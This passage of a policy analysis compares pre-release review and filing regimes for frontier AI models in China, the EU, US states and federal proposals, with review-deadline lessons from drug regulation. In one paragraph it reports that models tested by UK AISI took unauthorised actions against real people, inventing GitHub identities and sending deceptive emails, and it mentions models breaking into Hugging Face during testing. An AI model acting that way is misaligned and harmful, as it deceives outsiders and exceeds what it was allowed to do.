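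The provider then submits the results, details of its training data and its lists of blocked keywords to its provincial cyberspace office. That office examines the file and can test the service itself. If satisfied, it passes the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which conducts its own review and may return questions. A successful provider receives a filing number, which it must display. The Interim Measures set no deadline for either office, and providers generally have to allow several months. Companies that build a service on somebody else's filed model can use a simpler local registration.

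China's older procedure for recommendation algorithms is a filing in the ordinary sense, which a provider completes within ten working days after starting its service. The generative AI procedure has the same Chinese name, *bei'an*, but a provider must complete it before releasing the service. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of Chinese companies had received clearance. The generative AI procedure is a form of approval because the office can examine the answers, ask for changes and withhold the filing number.

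The procedure lets many products through. The Cyberspace Administration had recorded 302 filed services by the end of 2024, but it publishes only the successful filings, so its refusal rate cannot be calculated. The criteria also differ from those of a Western safety review. Carvao points out that the Chinese system is tied to information control, and much of the testing is for politically forbidden content. A service can pass without anyone establishing whether it could help someone build a weapon.

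### One model in four places

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion wants to launch a model called Heron everywhere on Monday, 1 March 2027. Training will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and Heron will be the company's first model of this size. The company has offices in New York and a Chinese affiliate that can file in China.

On 1 September 2026 the developer settles the training plan and so knows that Heron will cross the European threshold. It has until 15 September to notify the Commission. If it notifies on that last day, it has until 13 October to confirm its framework. It must file its New York disclosure statement by 1 January 2027, two months before the launch, because the RAISE Act covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it. Training ends on 1 December, and on 15 December the Chinese affiliate submits its security assessment to the provincial office.

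| | In place before 1 March | Needed on 1 March | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety framework | Transparency report on the website | Next summary of internal-use risk |
| New York | Published framework, disclosure statement, payment of any assessed share | Transparency report on the website | Summary for the first quarter, by 30 April |
| European Union | Notification, confirmed framework | Model report with the AI Office, unless the delay applies | Full report by 22 March if the company used the delay |
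| China | Security assessment, submitted file | Filing number | If the two offices take five months, the number arrives in mid-May |

The company can therefore decide on its own to start selling Heron in three of the four places on 1 March. The Chinese launch comes about eleven weeks later, on a date the company could not have promised in advance.

On 8 March a researcher gets Heron to write working instructions for disabling a water plant. California's attorney general can ask whether the company followed its framework and whether its report was misleading, and can sue for a penalty. New York's can do much the same. Neither statute lets the state suspend the model. The AI Office can demand the underlying test results, evaluate Heron and then require the company to restrict it, but this takes time, and European customers can use Heron in the meantime unless the company withdraws it. In China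 the service has not opened yet, and whether the review would have caught the problem depends on whether the reviewers were looking for it.

### Speed and prevention

Supporters of filing point first to speed, because new models now come out within months of each other and a company that files can launch on the day it chooses. Carvao reports that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would accept reviews that last days or weeks but fears a bloated bureaucracy. Filing also leaves responsibility with the developer, who knows the model best. Without government approval to point to, the developer has more reason to keep testing, and the device cases suggest that injured people may find it easier to sue.

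That argument depends on the developer having enough to lose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as damage of more than $1 billion, but its maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. Victims can claim damages separately under other laws, but a company may not have the money to pay them. A report that arrives on release day also gives nobody time to object. The law could easily fix the timing by making the full report due two or three weeks before release. A regulator with emergency powers could then act in time, and the developer would still decide whether to release. Some bills in Congress go further and add a formal review period.

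Of these options, only prior approval delays the release of a dangerous model by default. Carvao, who opposes a licensing regime, accepts that the public gains nothing when a model's dangerous hacking abilities are discovered only after launch. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led international group, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Such testing does not by itself require a licence, but if a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to be able to stop its release, and a company facing competitors may not want to.

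The best reply is that the approving body may not be able to do the job well. The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as controlling deployment. An agency that cannot test a model well will either accept what the developer tells it or delay everything, because the public will blame it for a disaster but hardly ever for a late product. Officials could also use the power to refuse for political ends if there are no clear standards, time limits and right of appeal, and Carvao gives this risk as a reason to keep any review narrow. Approval at release also comes too late for dangers that arise in internal testing, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

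Better drafting and more staff can meet most of these objections, as they have in aviation, but both take years to put in place. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, an early filing and an effective power to stop the model give much of the protection with less delay. The case for prior approval is much stronger when a developer wants to publish the weights of a highly capable model, because they cannot be recalled once published.

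## Government testing before release: who goes first and what access they get

American developers let the US government test frontier models by agreement, because no federal statute requires it. In 2026 the White House added a second arrangement, which mainly covers when officials get a model, when selected companies get it, and whether a foreign government may test it first.

### What CAISI can examine

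CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson said that the two older agreements now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlines the terms. CAISI can test a model before its public release, test it again afterwards and carry out research with the developer. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. This is the right version for measuring dangerous abilities, because testers can't judge how well a model could write malicious code if it refuses to write any. Specialists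 from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the work can take place in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

CAISI is small for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November Associated Press story in La Nación. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills the post temporarily. The government has renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

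CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people expect closer ties to bring the centre money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften or bury its findings. The critics' worry seems more serious. CAISI cannot stop a release, so its influence depends on who reads its results. If only the developer and the White House see them, nobody else can tell whether a company launched a model despite a warning.

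### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a system of early government access. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which already had the testing agreements, was only to be consulted.

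The three departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model above the threshold can become a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified, a developer cannot tell from public information whether its model will qualify, although officials may share their assessments with developers. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

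The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Naming one official makes it clear who is responsible, while several companies' own frameworks leave this unclear. But the order sets no deadline for the decision and gives developers no way to appeal it.

Under the order, a developer can then give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many reports have misstated this timing. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, for example, describes the period as the 30 days before public release. The legal analysis in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the timing correctly.

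Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. Under the order, the government's access can begin on 1 September, 30 days before the banks get the model and 61 days before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, officials would get the model on 2 October, a day after the banks. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partner and public releases, so a developer cannot calculate a public launch date from the 30-day figure alone.

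An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, saying he disliked parts of the text and worried about competition with China. The version he signed in June had the shorter period. Mondaq calls the reduction the most significant change and a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Early access is valuable because a bank or software company can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get such tools, but it has no criteria for choosing partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at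 the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that the government could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. Published criteria would make an unfair choice easier to spot, though they would not remove that risk.

The last clause of section 3 disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, but it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and later in June the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, to restrict two Anthropic models. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if a review took 45 days, the developer could not sue on the basis of the order's 30-day limit.

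### GPT-5.6: a request, a preview and a launch

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before officials had finished designing the system. On Wednesday 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. A source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

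OpenAI began a limited preview on Friday 26 June, with about 20 partners according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. OpenAI wrote publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman told employees that the administration would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information that Cybersecurity Dive quoted. If Altman's description was accurate, officials could veto individual customers, which goes further than the joint selection in the executive order.

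CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch date that night and released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law, since OpenAI had received a request and no binding order. In practice, OpenAI held back a finished product, let officials vet its customers and launched once the officials were satisfied. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI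 had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. Because there was no formal decision, it is doubtful that anyone could have challenged the delay in court.

On the first day of the preview, OpenAI published a blog post, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that opposed making government control over access "the long-term default". The company argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. It said it was complying because this seemed the surest way to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in launching early, but its point about defenders has some merit, since twenty organisations got a head start in repairing their software over thousands of others with the same weaknesses. However, the delay also kept the model from attackers, and a wait of under two weeks was a small drawback if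 the extra tests were useful. Outsiders cannot judge whether they were, because neither side publicly explained what CAISI had found or what had changed between 26 June and 7 July.

The sequence also differed from the one in the executive order, in which the government finishes examining the model before other partners get it. Officials had seen GPT-5.6's abilities in advance, but CAISI ran additional tests while the first customers were already using it. This overlap has an advantage when a model stays on the developer's computers, because some defenders can start work at once and the developer can still quickly cut off 20 customers if a test goes badly.

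### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On 3 August the administration confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day it briefed a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to take part. The administration did not plan to publish the document, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it still had not.

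Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One source said that officials had defined neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk".
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the one they will launch.
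- Officials from several agencies run the review together.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have limited use of it.

As with developers' own tests, testing a late version gives more reliable results but leaves little time for retraining. CAISI's agreements allow earlier contact, and a developer that expects problems would benefit from using them before the 30 days start.

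The limit on employees' access is unusual. It would temporarily reduce the risks of internal use, but it would also be expensive. At a company of 60 people whose engineers write most of their code with the new model, work could slow for a month, and the company would need to know that before volunteering.

Companies that missed the briefing may not know the framework's terms. Semafor pointed out that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. If they do, they would be accepting terms they had not read, possibly including who may copy the model and what happens after a bad result. If they stay out, customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. The framework also appears to leave out developers of open-weight models, and some of them do not know whether they could submit a model. Leaving them out is odd on safety grounds, since developers cannot take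 back weights once they are published.

Supporters and opponents of enforceable federal rules both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports such rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes them, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" devised in secret.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to the procedure, so the government could publish the definitions, the time limits, the rules on employees' access and an address for submissions. People could then check whether a small company waited longer than a large one.

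### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities*. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

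The accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

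None of the four layers is a government test, and none has to be complete before a release. A company could release a model before receiving the auditor's criticism and still keep its promise, provided that the board committee made sure the problems were fixed. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the document appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The document also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

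The board committee could be the most useful part, because a committee that hears directly from auditors is harder for a chief executive to bypass. It would have much more influence if the companies agreed not to launch until the committee had seen the audit.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is responsible for following up the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Another member, Emil Michael, will set up a system for developers to warn the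 government of hacks and other incidents. The task force also ordered the president's science advisers to report on AI risks, but members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents where an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Under these practices, as summarised in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assess the risks before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and go ahead only when their leadership is satisfied. The guidance therefore covers the testing stage, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and comes well before the 30-day review would begin.

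Some members of Congress want to replace these voluntary arrangements. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release or after substantial modifications. The review would extend to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk. This would give the NSA a real say in whether a model is released, which it lacks under the executive order.

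### American testers and British testers

UK AISI regularly tests American models before release, also by voluntary agreement. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

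Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Bloomberg reported that the institute received no explanation, so it is unclear whether the White House's request was the cause. OpenAI declined to comment on the request. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

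The White House soon changed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access without the administration objecting. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Asked how long this would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

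The American case for testing first has some merit. A model that finds flaws in widely used software can reveal how to attack American hospitals and power companies, and each additional government with access is another place the model or its findings could leak from. A developer's home government is also best able to stop a release if the results are alarming. Developers would find it easier to plan around a fixed, public order than around private requests that change within three weeks.

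One argument against letting the Americans test first is that British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and face the same attackers once the model is out. "These risks do not stop at national borders," the British government said in response to the reports. The order also makes the British body wait for the American one, which has a smaller budget. Testing in turn takes longer than testing at the same time, so if the launch date does not move, the second tester has less time and its findings may arrive too late to affect the release.

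An incident at UK AISI supports both sides. Nolan reported that during cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. This allowed it to find behaviour that a developer would want to know about before a launch, but the test also affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Each additional tester increases the chance of an accident, which is a reason to require secure test environments in every country, including the United States.

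The US can achieve its stated aim without making Britain wait for the model. Both bodies could receive it on the same day if they agree to report any weakness they find in American systems to CISA first and keep it confidential until it is fixed. If the US insists on a head start, that head start should be short and have a fixed end. The September request reportedly lasted until the US review was complete, so British testers could not know when they could start. Narayan attributes the renewed access to conversations between the two governments and the companies. A developer planning a launch in 2027 would be wise to check with both governments before setting its testing schedule.

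## Setting deadlines, and what happens when a reviewer is late

When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep their newest models from British testers, nobody announced when the wait would end. A fixed deadline would have helped, but the number of days is only one of four things to set for a review. The others are what starts the clock, what can pause or extend it, and the default rule, which determines whether the model can be released if the reviewer misses the deadline.

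How long a developer waits for a decision depends partly on when the review clock starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish an ordinary review of a drug with a new active ingredient in ten months, but that period starts after a 60-day check of the application, so the company waits about a year. An AI law could start the clock when the developer asks for a review, when testers can first run the model, or when the agency accepts the file as complete. Starting at acceptance gives the agency the most control, because an official who is short of staff can delay the start by repeatedly finding something missing. A drafter can prevent this by giving the agency a week to list the gaps, after which the file counts as complete.

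Pauses need limits too. If testers ask for a log and the developer takes eight days to find it, those eight days should not count against the testers. But if every question stops the clock, a question sent on the 29th day can extend a 30-day review indefinitely. It is safer to allow a pause only for essential information, and to resume the countdown as soon as the developer supplies it.

If a law sets a deadline but doesn't specify what happens when the agency misses it, US courts often let the agency act late. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), a statute gave the Secretary of Labor 120 days to decide complaints about misused grants. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary could still decide them after the 120 days. So a developer that releases its model the day after the reviewer misses its deadline could still face a ban a month later, when customers already rely on the model.

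### The clocks in current proposals

Under the American AI Security Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government had not finished by then, MeriTalk reports. The NSA could extend a review only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Because the bill also covers substantially modified models, a developer that released one every two months would have a model under review for half the year, or all year if the NSA took every extension.

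Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, so the agency would lose much of its influence by finishing late. This gives it a strong reason to finish on time, but also a reason to issue broad, cautious recommendations on the 59th day, while the tests are still running.

Senate Democrats proposed a longer period in their AI Safety Board bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require access to a model 45 days before release. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). The Senate has not voted on the bill's merits.

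Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require a developer to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before introducing the model into commerce. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the developer would not need approval or have to adopt any safeguards. The bill needs no default rule, because the developer could release the model after 21 days whether or not the NSA had finished testing.

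The July bill does not define introduction into commerce, so it is unclear whether the 21 days count back from the public launch or from a preview for 20 partners, such as the one OpenAI held for GPT-5.6. A developer that breaks the access rule would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", but the NSA has no deadline for giving that guidance. A company that handed over its model one day late could therefore owe more the longer the agency took. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access.

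Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. "Deploy" includes any access outside the developer's custody, so a preview for partners would count.

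The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no time limit for the testing and does not make release depend on the result. A developer could argue that it may deploy as soon as it has joined the programme and answered every request, which could put a model on sale the day testing began. The department could reply that taking part means waiting until the tests are over, which would let a slow tester hold up a release indefinitely. One more sentence in the bill, stating whether developers must wait for the tests to finish, would settle the matter.

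OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Congress would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

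A 2024 Senate bill, which AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists as defunct, allowed much more time. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, a Commerce Department official would have had 90 days from accepting the developer's notice to complete a review, and five more to announce the result. After a refusal, the developer could have asked for a second review on the same terms and for a ruling from the Commerce Secretary within a further 90 days. Together, these steps could have taken 280 days. The bill set no deadline for accepting the notice.

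The 2024 bill also had no explicit rule for a missed deadline. It barred only models that the official had prohibited, and it did not require developers to wait during the 90 days, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Because knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison, few companies would have relied on these gaps.

| Proposal | Time for review | Can a bad result prevent release? | If the reviewer is late |
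|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | Generally, until the developer carries out the recommendations | Release allowed |
| Warner's July bill | At least 21 days' access | No | Release allowed after 21 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No limit | No | No rule |
| OpenAI's proposal | A limit that Congress would set | No | Release allowed |
| 2024 Senate bill | 90 days from acceptance, plus 5 for notice | Yes | No express rule |

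### Choosing the default rule

Khan objects to OpenAI's default rule mainly because the review would have the least effect when CAISI was most overloaded. Several developers may launch within weeks of each other, and a centre that could examine one model properly might then have to examine four. Khan proposes either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI has now. Even with that much money, Khan expects CAISI to struggle to hire experts and set up classified computing, but thinks computing power for the tests would be a smaller problem.

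There is still a good case for allowing release by default when a reviewer misses the deadline. If the release stays barred, officials can refuse a model by doing nothing, and the developer has no decision to appeal. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to prevent a single government censor from controlling whether a company can release a model.

The better choice depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model if a late test finds a danger. It can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. A law could therefore give a late reviewer one two-week extension, which a named senior official would have to justify in writing. After that, the developer could offer the model as a service but could not publish the weights until the agency or a court had decided. Stop orders can also have an expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would lapse after 45 or 90 days, according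 to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

### Reviews in turn and at the same time

When several bodies test a model, the order in which they work can matter more than any single deadline. Suppose a model needs three reviews: a cybersecurity agency takes 21 days, a biosecurity laboratory takes 30 and a team that tests safeguards takes 21. The reviews take 72 days if they are done one after another, but 30 if they all start together.

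Suppose the safeguards team finds a fault on its ninth day. The developer needs ten days to repair it, and all three reviewers then test the repaired model from the beginning.

| | In turn | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault found | Day 60 | Day 9 |
| Repair finished | Day 70 | Day 19 |
| All tests repeated | Day 142 | Day 49 |

The fault adds 70 days when the reviewers work in turn and 19 when they work together. Most of the difference arises because, when they work in turn, the cybersecurity agency and the biosecurity laboratory have already spent 51 days on a version that the developer then replaces. If the safeguards team went first, reviewing in turn would take 91 days despite the fault. It would also take 91 days in the original order if only the safeguards team had to retest, but someone would first have to establish that the repair had not changed the results of the other tests.

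Each extra reviewer also makes it more likely that somebody will be late. If three reviewers each have a 0.9 probability of finishing on time and their delays are independent, the probability that all three finish on time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the default rule applies to about one release in four. In practice, delays often have a shared cause, such as a government shutdown. The default rule would apply to one release in ten if all three reviewers were always late together, and to three in ten if no two were ever late on the same release. Drafters should therefore expect it to apply regularly, even with reliable reviewers.

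Reviewing a model in turn still has advantages. A test that needs few resources can go first, so that a model that fails it never takes up the laboratory's time. Later reviewers can build on earlier results. For example, if the laboratory has already measured the model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards team will know which ones to concentrate on. Fewer organisations hold the model at once, which reduces the risk of a leak or of an accident like the one at UK AISI in July. Everyone also tests the same version, whereas in simultaneous reviews a repair made for one reviewer can make the other two reviewers' results out of date.

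Sharing findings can also do harm, because a laboratory may search less thoroughly after hearing that the cybersecurity agency found nothing. For most models, a few days of screening followed by simultaneous reviews would keep much of the benefit of working in turn and take far less time. The reviewers would need a common rule for what happens after a repair, and one person with the authority to tell them all to stop. OpenAI's proposal allows some overlap, since developers could share a model with outside evaluators before or during CAISI's review.

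### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of a safety review comes from drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for finishing its reviews. If the agency misses a target, the drug still can't be sold. The agency can also meet its target by sending the company a list of problems instead of an approval. It still has strong reasons to finish on time, because the fees pay for much of its staff and Congress has to renew them every five years.

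Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA's review deadlines had caused approvals to bunch in the weeks just before them. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The odds that a company would discontinue at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet strength, were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). The intervals are wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

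Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA objected in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the link remained. Anyone who quotes the original odds ratios should mention the correction. Better records still could not settle whether the deadline caused the problems. Drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to review, so they tend to be still under review as the deadline approaches, and they might have caused more problems however long the FDA had taken.

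Later studies mostly support the link. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 had a later safety event such as a withdrawal or a new serious warning. Drugs approved close to a deadline had such events at 1.9 times the rate of others. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of drugs with longer reviews, which suggests that the FDA can safely review straightforward cases quickly.

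In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) showed that drug approvals in several countries rise in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were linked to more hospital stays and deaths. These dates have nothing to do with a drug's chemistry, so hurried work is a more plausible explanation than the difficulty of the review, although officials may still choose which files to clear before they leave.

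Drug reviews would not necessarily be better without deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to medicines under the 1992 law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. Releasing an AI model that helps hospitals repair their software sooner would also bring its benefits sooner, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. The drug studies support letting reviewers extend the deadline for a difficult case if they give reasons, and publishing how many decisions are made in the last few days before a deadline. If approvals cluster in those days and the models approved then cause more incidents, the deadline is probably too short or the agency too small.

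### Free speech and the length of a review

In the United States, the Constitution may also limit how long a review can take. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that block speech before it takes place. If releasing a model is protected speech, a law that requires permission first resembles a film censor's licence, for which the Supreme Court has set rules.

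In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), an exhibitor had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state conceded that it would have licensed the film. The Court overturned his conviction anyway, because an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to start a court case himself and could wait months for a decision. It laid down three requirements:

- The censor must license the film or go to court within a specified and brief period, and must prove there that the film is unprotected.
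- Any restraint before the court's decision must be as short as possible and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

Later cases dealt with specific time limits. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court rejected a Chicago procedure that gave the city 50 to 57 days before it had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court allowed customs officers 14 days to start a case over seized pictures and gave the trial court 60 days to decide it.

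The Court has been more lenient where officials do not judge what people want to say. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for sexually oriented businesses, the leading opinion still required a time limit and prompt court review, but did not require the city to start the court case. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that permits for large events in parks need not meet the *Freedman* requirements if the rules do not depend on the event's content. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), it accepted ordinary court procedures for reviewing adult bookshop licences, provided that judges decide promptly.

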